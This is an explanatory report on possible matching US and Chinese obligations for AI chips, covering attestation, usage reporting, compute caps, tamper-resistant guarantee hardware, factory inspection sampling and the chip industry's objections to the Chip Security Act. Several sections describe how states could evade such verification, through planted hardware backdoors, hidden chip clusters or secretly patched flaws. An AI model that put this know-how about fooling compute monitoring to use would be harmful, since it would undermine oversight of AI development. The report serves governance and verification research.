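# Matching obligations on American and Chinese AI chips: would Washington accept them, and would the deal last?

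## What matching obligations on American and Chinese AI chips would involve

Matching obligations on AI chips are duties that the United States and China would each place on the AI accelerators in their own data centres, on condition that the other does the same. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend, do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. There are three main candidates for these obligations. Attestation requires a chip to produce a signed statement about its identity and software that can be checked remotely. Usage reporting discloses how much computing took place, where, and for what kind of work. A cap limits the computing power that may go into a single training run, cluster, company or country.

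The case for matching obligations starts with the fact that a rule on one country's chips leaves the other's unrestricted. If only Washington limited large training runs, Chinese developers could exceed the limit, and American developers could do the same if only Beijing set one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state that restrains itself alone can lose its strategic position and, for some risks, gain little safety, because a dangerous system built by its rival can still do damage worldwide. Each government therefore wants the other bound and has a reason not to commit first. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study of tamper-resistant security hardware for AI chips, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect major governments to want assurance about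 their rivals before regulating their own AI industries.

In such a deal, each state demonstrates its own compliance and checks the other's. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call these roles Prover and Verifier. The evidence from each country's chips therefore has to satisfy the other country's officials. Most of the technical difficulty comes from that requirement.

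### Attestation

Attestation begins in the factory, where the maker gives each chip its own pair of cryptographic keys. The maker burns the private key into the silicon, where it should stay, and issues a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an explainer from an industry standards body, describes the next steps. The chip signs claims about itself and sends them, with the certificate, to a verifier. The verifier checks the claims against a policy and grants or withholds something depending on the result. Without that last step, attestation has no effect on security.

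On an Nvidia data-centre GPU, the sequence is roughly as follows. During start-up the chip measures its firmware and selected settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. The verifier then checks the certificate, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked it, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each software release. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of the resulting token, including the firmware version, a pass or fail for the measurements and a true or false for the nonce. Nvidia also runs a remote service that makes the comparison and signs the result. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says customers can show that token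 to third parties. An international agreement would need this, since the verifier may never get near the machine.

A valid signature proves only that a key certified by Nvidia signed the report recently and that the firmware matched Nvidia's reference. It does not show what the chip is computing or for whom, whether the approved firmware is harmless, or, by itself, where the chip is. Trusted Computing Group points out that a software hash means little until somebody ties it to an audit or to published code, and that an opaque hash is worthless if a state has compelled the cloud provider to install compromised software. Such state compulsion is the central case for an agreement between two states.

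A chip can also fail a check when nobody has tampered with it. On certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs memory faults by permanently switching off the bad channels. Older drivers did not recognise the change, so the GPUs failed attestation, and Nvidia had to tell customers that a failure might come from a repair rather than an attack. A company and its cloud provider would treat such a failure as a support issue, but between Washington and Beijing it could lead to an accusation of cheating.

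Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Attestation helps mostly with the first, because a chip in a secret data centre gives inspectors no signed report to check.

Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, which would show that a chip trained a particular model, not just that it runs genuine firmware. The chip would sign a record of the code and data that produced a given model or output. If the chip also had secure boot, which loads only approved system software, and nobody could disable that protection unnoticed, an operator could not skip or delete a record undetected. Developers have already released a limited open-source version of these certificates.

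The weak point is the security of the underlying hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Engineers usually cannot patch a flaw in silicon after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

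### Usage reporting

The phrase "usage reporting" covers several quite different arrangements, depending on who writes the report and who reads it.

The cheaper kind of report comes from the operator, the company running the data centre, which states how many chips it has, how long they ran and for which customers. This needs no new hardware, but its reliability depends on the operator's honesty and the penalties for lying. The other kind comes from the chip itself. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that chips could report how much computing was used, or the type of training data, without exposing the code or the data. Petrie and colleagues add that devices could combine their signed figures into one statement, for instance that training a model took fewer than a given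 number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training effort), and keep the exact number private.

Reports from chips are harder to fake than reports from operators, but they contain less information. A chip can report only on the computation, whereas the operator knows who the customer is. Petrie and colleagues concede that the computation does not reveal some distinctions, such as whether a person searching for software vulnerabilities means to repair or exploit them. A working scheme would probably need both kinds of report, with the chip's figures used to check the operator's.

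Reports to one's own government, such as those required by the Biden administration's since-revoked Executive Order 14110, are ordinary domestic regulation. They give a rival no assurance unless the government shares some of the information. Reports to the rival or to a joint body do give assurance, but they reveal the scale and timing of national AI projects. Baker and colleagues sketch an intermediate option in which cloud providers or host governments report violations on their own territory to an international verifier. Failure to report would count as a sign of complicity.

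In a matching deal, who reads the reports probably matters more than who writes them. Even if two countries each ran a strict domestic reporting system with identically worded rules, neither would know whether the other's system was real.

### Caps

Negotiators could attach a cap to any of four things, and each version needs different information.

- A cap per training run limits the operations that go into one model, roughly the number of chips times their speed times the running time. Petrie and colleagues argue that suitably equipped chips could prove this total, or prove that a given set of chips has never trained a model above the threshold. The hard part is recognising that jobs on different days or at different sites belong to the same run.
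- A cap per cluster limits how many chips can work closely together. The CNAS paper describes doing this by restricting high-bandwidth communication to a set number of chips, which makes a larger group too slow for frontier training. Its weakness is training spread across several sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that this will cost little efficiency.
- A cap per company needs information that no chip holds, namely who owns or rents it. Regulators would have to work from ownership records and cloud contracts, and decide how to treat subsidiaries and state-backed laboratories.
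- A cap per country needs a count of all the relevant chips on a territory. Petrie and colleagues expect that comprehensive verification would take an international registry of powerful AI chips and monitoring of the factories that make them. The two sides would also have to agree on how to count chips that a company rents abroad.

A cap also needs a means of enforcement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips produce proof of what they did, and governments decide how to respond to violations. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block work that breaks rules both sides have signed. One blocking mechanism in the CNAS paper is offline licensing. A chip uses up a licence as it performs operations, then slows down or stops until it gets another, so whoever issues the licences can switch off the chips. Baker and colleagues warn of the risk of adversarial use and mention requiring several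 parties to approve any enforcement action. Two agreements with the same cap could therefore differ greatly in political terms, depending on whether the chips enforce it. Petrie and colleagues argue that hardware restricted to verification would give states no new coercive power.

### Which chips the duties would cover

On the American side, Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators to anyone the export rules allow. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, also design their own: Google has the TPU, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. These chips are too important to leave out. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes the chip as the most efficient system the company has deployed for inference, the running of finished models. A deal that covered only Nvidia would encourage companies to move work to chips without the obligation, including allied designs such as those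 of the British firm Graphcore.

China has more designers, though Huawei's Ascend line gets most of the attention. The others include Cambricon, Enflame, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar Corex, MetaX, Moore Threads, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Baidu's unit Kunlunxin. Beijing's vetting does not yet cover all of them. In May 2026 two state evaluation centres published their first "secure and reliable" list for AI chips, with nine chips from seven makers. Cambricon, Enflame and Kunlunxin were missing, according to Li's report for the business outlet Yicai, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*. Being listed helps a chip enter critical sectors in China, but it is not evidence that the chip can attest to a foreign party.

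Negotiators would also have to decide whether an obligation falls on the company that designed a chip or the data centre that runs it. Nvidia chips run in China, some of them smuggled, and the deal would have to make someone responsible for them.

### What the chips can already do

American chips already offer a good deal of attestation, because cloud customers want it. Nvidia introduced it for data-centre GPUs with the H100 in 2023, as part of confidential computing, which shields data from the cloud operator even while the chip is processing it. Nvidia markets the combination for training on personal data, running models on company secrets and protecting models from theft. AMD lists secure boot and device-identity attestation for its MI350 series, and promises secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs for the newer MI400.

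The hyperscalers differ in what their hardware can attest to. Google extended its hardware security architecture to its own chips with the sixth-generation TPU, and in its private AI service only attested workloads run on the trusted machines. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets a customer prove that a rented machine started up with trusted software and drivers, and a talk at the company's conference, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, described extending this to machines with AI accelerators. The signature there covers the computer around a Trainium chip, not the chip itself. Microsoft says it developed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, with AMD, Google and Nvidia. A root of trust is the small piece of hardware on which a chip's later security checks depend. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Caliptra supplies attestation and a unique identity in Google's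 hardware. Microsoft's part in the project does not establish that its Maia chips can attest to an outsider.

Companies built these features for customers who don't trust the cloud operator. Under an arms-control agreement, the potential cheater is the chip's owner, who may have a state's laboratories and unlimited time to work on the hardware. The CNAS paper warns that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand such an attacker. The commercial features also cover only identity and software integrity, so usage reports and caps would need further engineering.

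In a security white paper, Huawei (2025) describes an arrangement close to Nvidia's, with a root of trust inside each Ascend processor, secure boot, and remote attestation that reports the chip's identity and security status. This is Huawei's own account, though it adds that several of the firmware components have passed an international security certification.

For the other Chinese makers, the best guide is an industry standard from the Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC), *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), which took effect on 28 May 2026. Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar Corex and T-Head all helped to draft it. Its mandatory features include a unique identifier, secure storage for keys, authenticity checks on firmware updates and a block on returning to older firmware. An identity certificate rooted in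 hardware, firmware checks at start-up and a protected environment for computation are only recommended and do not count towards conformity. A chip can therefore conform without being able to perform attestation. The certificate and its private key make a report hard to forge, whereas anyone can copy a bare identifier into a false report. The standard has no provision for usage reporting to an outside party or for caps.

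Some Chinese engineers are going further. A patent application by Hou, Yan and colleagues (2025), *一种对异构计算设备进行安全认证、密钥交换的方法及装置*, from an Ant Group affiliate and the Southern University of Science and Technology, describes an accelerator card and a security chip inside one housing. A sensor records any attempt to open the housing, and the security chip signs a report that includes the sensor's records. The design broadly resembles the tamper-resistant enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose, though a patent application is far from a product.

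### Equal rules, equal burdens and one-sided inducements

Rules that are worded the same for both countries can still burden one more than the other. Suppose both governments required every new AI chip to carry a hardware-rooted identity certificate and to answer remote attestation requests. Nvidia could meet most of that with what it ships today, and so could Huawei, if its white paper is accurate. A Chinese designer that had built only to the mandatory half of the CSAC standard might need new silicon. Negotiators could even out the burden with unequal rules, such as a later deadline for designers whose chips lack a hardware key. Caps can have the opposite effect, since the same limit for both countries may be more restrictive for the one with more computing power.

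A two-sided deal also differs from a one-sided inducement, in which China gets a benefit in return for features on Chinese chips and American chips carry no new obligation. A deal would be two-sided if both countries required attestation in every data centre above a certain size and each could check the other's signatures. An example of an inducement would be Washington licensing a shipment of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers because Huawei had agreed to open Ascend's attestation to American inspectors.

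The American government has already considered a related bargain. In October 2023 the Commerce Department invited proposals to exempt chips from its export controls if their hardware could limit the training of large, dangerous models. The CNAS paper recommends building on this with conditional export licences. Those conditions would apply to American chips, but only to exported ones.

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have formally proposed matching features on both countries' chips. Official talks have dealt with other subjects. When the United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China in September, it kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two governments agreed on an incident channel within the week, according to *China and the US agree to set up a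 new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November understanding that came with no explanation of how it would work. Researchers are still doing the detailed thinking about verification, and some Chinese and Western researchers now write together. One such paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines what the two countries could check about each other's AI and where the limits lie.

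## The case for the same features on both sides' chips

Researchers who design two-sided regimes largely agree that each government is reluctant to restrain its own developers alone. They argue that evidence of the other side's restraint has to come from the hardware in both countries, because outsiders can tell little about what a data centre computes. A government that lets a rival check its data centres will also want to check the rival's. If they are right, features on Chinese chips alone can't support an agreement to limit AI.

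### Why evidence has to flow in both directions

Vice President JD Vance expressed this reluctance in a 2025 interview. Asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both want a deal but not sign it because neither can tell whether the other will keep it. Baker and colleagues see the same worry affecting domestic law. Lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead, and Beijing retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

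In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security around American models preserve the American lead. Washington could then govern frontier AI through domestic law. The case for a matching deal therefore depends partly on how close Chinese developers are to American ones.

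The evidence has to come from hardware in or near the chips that records the work as it happens. Satellites and spies can show how many data centres a country has and how much power they draw, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they can reliably reveal the computations inside. Ordinary inspections have a similar problem because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, computations leave no physical trace, unlike enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors can measure.

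"In or near" matters because a recorder on a data centre's network cables might work as well as a feature inside each chip. Strictly, the argument supports matching evidence from both countries' data centres, and matching features on chips are one way to get it.

The claim that each side will demand evidence in return rests more on incentives than on any record of negotiations. Showing a rival what your computers do may expose military work or trade secrets, and a government is more likely to take that risk if it gets the same view of the other side. This symmetry isn't needed when one state supplies chips or knowledge to another, because the recipient has to show that it isn't misusing them and the supplier has much less to prove. In an agreement to limit AI development, however, both sides have to show that they are complying. The United States might be able to buy evidence from Chinese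 data centres, but Beijing would still have no way to know whether American developers were keeping to the limits.

### A device that both governments could trust

The most ambitious hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second chip, called the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. It can sign statements about what the AI chip has done, or block work that breaks a rule. If somebody tries to break into the enclosure, the device disables itself.

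In a two-sided deal, the same device has to satisfy both the data centre's owner, who worries that it will leak secrets, and the foreign inspector, who worries that it will give false reports. In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEGs that the British research agency ARIA commissioned, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe several ways to build such a device.

The quickest option is to take an existing design and open it to international review. Commercial security modules are a poor fit because their makers expect attackers weaker than a state, work under pressure to ship, and often tie the security functions to proprietary processors. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are more promising, but reviewers would still have to look for deliberately planted weaknesses. Observers have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards,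 so a Chinese reviewer would have grounds for suspicion. Aarne and Petrie propose that the designers justify each choice in detail to show that they had no ulterior motive.

Some governments might still refuse any design they had not helped to make. Engineers from both sides could then design the features together from scratch, and a choice that nobody could justify would stand out during the work. Aarne and Petrie think joint design suits the enclosure best. Experts can check a processor's logic and software after the fact with fairly mature methods, but they have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier will hold.

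If the two sides can't work together at all, they could use two guarantee processors built to the same specification, with each bloc designing and manufacturing one. All traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs ever differed. A backdoor in either processor would achieve little, because the other would not produce the same output. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

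Aarne and Petrie suggest, purely as an illustration, that the second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which they do not consider prohibitive. On a $30,000 chip, that would mean $3,000 instead of $1,500. No one has built such a device, so these figures are closer to a guess than an estimate.

Both sides must still trust the component that compares the two outputs and the enclosure that protects the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. The locking rule creates another weakness, because a bloc that hid a trigger in its own processor could make the outputs differ on purpose and shut down the other side's chips. Chip companies fear backdoors of this kind in any mandated feature. The design therefore protects secrets and honest reporting better than it protects a country's continued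 use of its hardware.

Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would have good reason to make them hard to open, because the other side's engineers would be trying to open them. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend the same swap for the processor, because its maker might be able to use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

Using two processors, one from each bloc, seems more reasonable given how hard it is to check somebody else's. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the known ways to confirm that a factory has not altered a chip and found that none gives enough protection alone. They recommend layers of checks and neutral verification bodies. With two processors, neither side has to prove that the other's is clean. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,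 points out that placing all the enforcement in one enclosure creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance is lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through it.

### Catching compromised devices at the factory

A trusted design is of little use if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch production on site and that independent facilities test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also take a small random sample of finished devices, attack the enclosures to see whether the devices disabled themselves, and image the chips in detail to compare them with the design.

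Suppose an attacker slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of everything the factory makes. Each compromised device escapes inspection with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If there are 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors examine one in every 1,000 finished devices, that chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

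The odds of detection rise quickly with the size of the fraud. At the same sampling rate, inspectors would have just under a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100 bad devices and about a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000. To reach 95% against 1,000 bad devices, they would need to sample about three in every 1,000. These figures assume that a close examination always finds the flaw. If examinations missed half of the flaws, the 63% would fall to about 39%.

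Whether that is good enough depends on what the cheater wants. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and anyone who needed that many compromised devices would probably be caught. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a finished model may take only one compromised device, which the sample would catch one time in 1,000. They suggest adding other obstacles, such as assigning devices to customers at random so that nobody could arrange to buy the compromised ones.

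### Proof or prohibition

Once both countries have trusted devices, they must decide whether the devices should only prove compliance or also block violations. In a verification-based agreement, each government would put FlexHEGs on a significant share of its data-centre chips. If one government broke the agreed norms or stopped supplying proof, the other would retaliate, most likely by abandoning the limits too.

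A ruleset-based agreement might, for example, have the devices block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed agreed safety tests. In the basic version Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of major states or blocs approves the rules. The factory loads the approvers' public keys into each device, which accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each version expires, perhaps after three months, and a device without a current version locks, so nobody can stay on an old one.

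If shared signing keys require both an American and a Chinese signature for any rule change, neither government can loosen or tighten the limits alone. This could appeal to whichever country is behind, because that country would keep a say over frontier AI even if its industry fell further back.

If talks have broken down when a version is about to expire and one government won't sign, chips in both countries stop. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. That may work for a larger group, but with only two approvers, any threshold creates a problem. If one signature is enough, either government could agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. If an extension takes a majority, both governments must sign, so each can again switch off the other's computing.

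Aarne and Petrie offer partial remedies. Chips could attest to the version they are running, although a government might claim some chips were missing. The signing keys could be kept inside secure hardware that numbers every signature. This would make it harder to approve two conflicting versions in secret, but the details need more research. Devices could fall back to a basic set of rules that always allows small computations. That would make the shutdown less severe, but would be very hard to build into early versions.

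A ruleset could also fail in a worse way, by binding only one side's chips. If China found a software flaw that freed all its devices from the rules, then refused to sign any further changes, American chips would remain bound. The same could happen the other way round. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

Largely for this reason, and with some support from a simple game-theory model, they think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. A government that detects cheating can drop its own limits at once. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse lean towards hardware that prevents violations, although Ammann also worked on the FlexHEG reports. They argue that AI could cause harm so severe that penalties afterwards would be useless. Aarne and Petrie accept that this would be a strong argument if a few hours of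 rule-breaking could bring catastrophe or a decisive advantage, but they do not find that currently plausible.

A verification agreement looks easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, because neither would give the other any power over its chips. But both would keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use all of it for the work the agreement had banned.

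### What the published proposals include

Researchers have put these pieces together in quite different ways. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of the eight are the work of Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. The others are:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues
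- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues
- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre
- *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues

The training cap in the table below is the most operations (FLOP) a proposal would allow in a training run. A kill-switch is a way to disable chips.

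| Proposal | On-chip checks | Usage reporting | Training cap | Cap on chip production | Kill-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | No | 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | No | Yes | 10²⁷ | No | Yes |
| Aguirre | No | Yes | 10²⁷ | No | Yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | No | None given | No | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | No | None given | No | No |
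| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None given | No | No |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | None given | No | Yes |

Four of the eight proposals include on-chip checks and five include usage reporting, but only Scher and colleagues combine both with a cap. The proposals differ mostly because each group set out to do something different. Four specify what states should prohibit, and three of those have no on-chip checks. The other four focus on verification methods and do not set a threshold. The highest proposed cap is 1,000 times the lowest. Washington therefore has no standard package that it could ask Beijing to match.

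Seven of the eight proposals, all but Aguirre's, include on-site inspectors, which is more than include anything listed in the table's columns. This suggests most of their designers don't expect chips alone to be enough for an agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the central question for matching obligations. Their main finding is a warning about hidden chips, which attestation cannot cover. Satellites can reliably find unconcealed facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But a hundred such chips fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container.

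### What could work before the chips are ready

One objection is that most of this technology doesn't exist yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering of computation and proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to put the features on every relevant chip.

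The designers mostly agree about the delay. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection need no new hardware either, though Baker and colleagues caution that how well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

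Inspectors could also check the wiring. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another while restricting the group's connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the model. The restriction would require only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

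Other devices can watch the chips from outside. Harack and colleagues think governments could design and deploy these devices in as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for a new on-chip feature. They don't require the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could more easily make them together or inspect them. Baker and colleagues describe power meters and other sensors that estimate how much computing a site has done. Inspectors could compare that estimate with the work the site declared, then rerun parts of the work to check whether the declarations were true.

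Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, which computes a hash of everything that passes. The foreign verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility that checks the work without revealing it. As with factory sampling, if the owner had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The device is meant to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving unnoticed, but it does not directly prevent the computation, and it depends on physical monitoring to ensure there is no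 other way out.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the idea to a complete system for rival states. The system is still being designed, but the goal is for it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployed in weeks or months.

Other early options may come from export enforcement. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They consider all of these methods feasible in about a year and suggest that they could also help monitor international agreements. But their plan relies on the American export-control system, so a two-sided deal would need some equivalent authority over chips in the United States and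 chips that China makes for itself.

Older chips would still have to be dealt with after new ones carry the right features. Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on manufacturers' records, then recall and refit some of the chips. The census would have reasonable information to start from. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG for existing chips in less than two years.

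These substitutes answer much of the objection about time, but they make the deal more intrusive. A mature FlexHEG might let a government prove compliance with a short signed message. Until then, which could be a long time, the same assurance could require Chinese inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI and finds that growing computing power gradually shortens the time available to respond to a secret breakout. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for just under 19 months. If they began such a pause before the new chips existed, they would probably have to rely on inspectors and off-chip devices throughout.

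## The chip industry's case against mandated features

Nvidia and its competitors would have to build most of these features, and the American chip industry has already fought a much smaller demand, the Chip Security Act. The bill, still before Congress, would make exporters verify where their advanced AI chips are, so that smugglers can't move them to China undetected. Most of the industry's public arguments about mandated features are about this bill.

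The committee version, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. A matching deal would also cover chips in American data centres and chips that China makes for itself. That would strengthen some of the industry's objections and greatly weaken others.

### Whether a remote feature is a vulnerability

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, makes the security objection most fully. The company published it in English and Chinese the week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

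Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch, which would let someone disable chips remotely, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Secure systems rely on several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring them down. But whoever gets control of a kill switch can turn off every chip that has one, and customers can't remove the switch. Nvidia compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

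Its historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read the encrypted traffic. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also opposes the bill, an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the access mechanism a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

Nvidia approves of remote functions when they are optional software that customers control, such as tools for diagnostics and performance monitoring. The point-by-point rebuttal in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* relies on this distinction. The fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that a chip's owner could run a location check as ordinary software that couldn't slow the chip, stop it or read what it is processing. The fund opposes kill switches too, and points to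 a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy was more worried about what might follow. An early Senate version of the bill told two departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, has since given this worry some support. He plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

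The CAIS Action Fund has the stronger argument on the current bill, because a location check that can't affect the chip is not a kill switch. But its reply works only because the bill requires so little. In the fund's words, the act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute," and companies would keep the data unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Neither reassurance would apply to a matching deal with usage reports or caps, because it would require information about what the chips compute, and some of that information would have to reach the rival government.

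Covering American data centres would also increase the security risk, though perhaps by less than expected. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that companies sell the same chips at home and to allies, so a flaw in a feature meant for exports could already expose American military and government systems. A matching deal would add to that risk because the feature would be switched on throughout American data centres, and Chinese engineers would have studied its design closely, since Beijing would have little reason to trust it otherwise.

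Putting the same feature on Chinese chips would help a little. If both countries used the same design, a flaw would expose both. If one government secretly fixed the flaw in its own chips, it would have to change their firmware, and attestation is meant to reveal such changes. But that government might be able to block attacks elsewhere on its network without changing the chips, then use the flaw against the other country.

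Nvidia's argument applies almost in full to a ruleset-based agreement, in which chips can refuse work, because an attacker who broke the feature might be able to shut down a large part of American computing. It applies only partly to a verification-based agreement, in which chips just sign statements about their work. An attacker who broke that feature might learn secrets or send false reports.

A verification-based agreement might be compatible with Nvidia's principle of user control. The operator could still be able to switch off the reporting software, as long as the other government could treat missing reports as a violation. But if switching it off would break the law, the operator has not consented in quite the sense Nvidia means.

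### Whether the technology works

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that the association's members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms." In July 2025, the association and other trade groups had already asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation, as Transformer reported in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

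The most discussed mechanism is a timed signal, or ping, which ASF and GeoComply describe in *The Chip Security Act* (2026). (ASF is an advocacy group. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the bill.) A trusted server at a known location sends the chip an attestation request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than about 200 km away. If somebody had moved the chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from a server in Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

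The owner can add delay to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Congestion and indirect cable routes also add delay, so a chip can sometimes look suspicious even when its owner has reported its location truthfully.

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The CAIS Action Fund adds that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop." The Fund also calls the trade groups' position circular, because they oppose deploying the technology and then object that nobody has tested it at global scale.

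Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, says Nvidia was more definite in private. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put anything in writing. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The account comes from Foster alone, who is promoting a bill, and it concerns only tracking chips' locations, not usage reports or caps. It is still easy to believe, because Nvidia already had software that could do much of the tracking.

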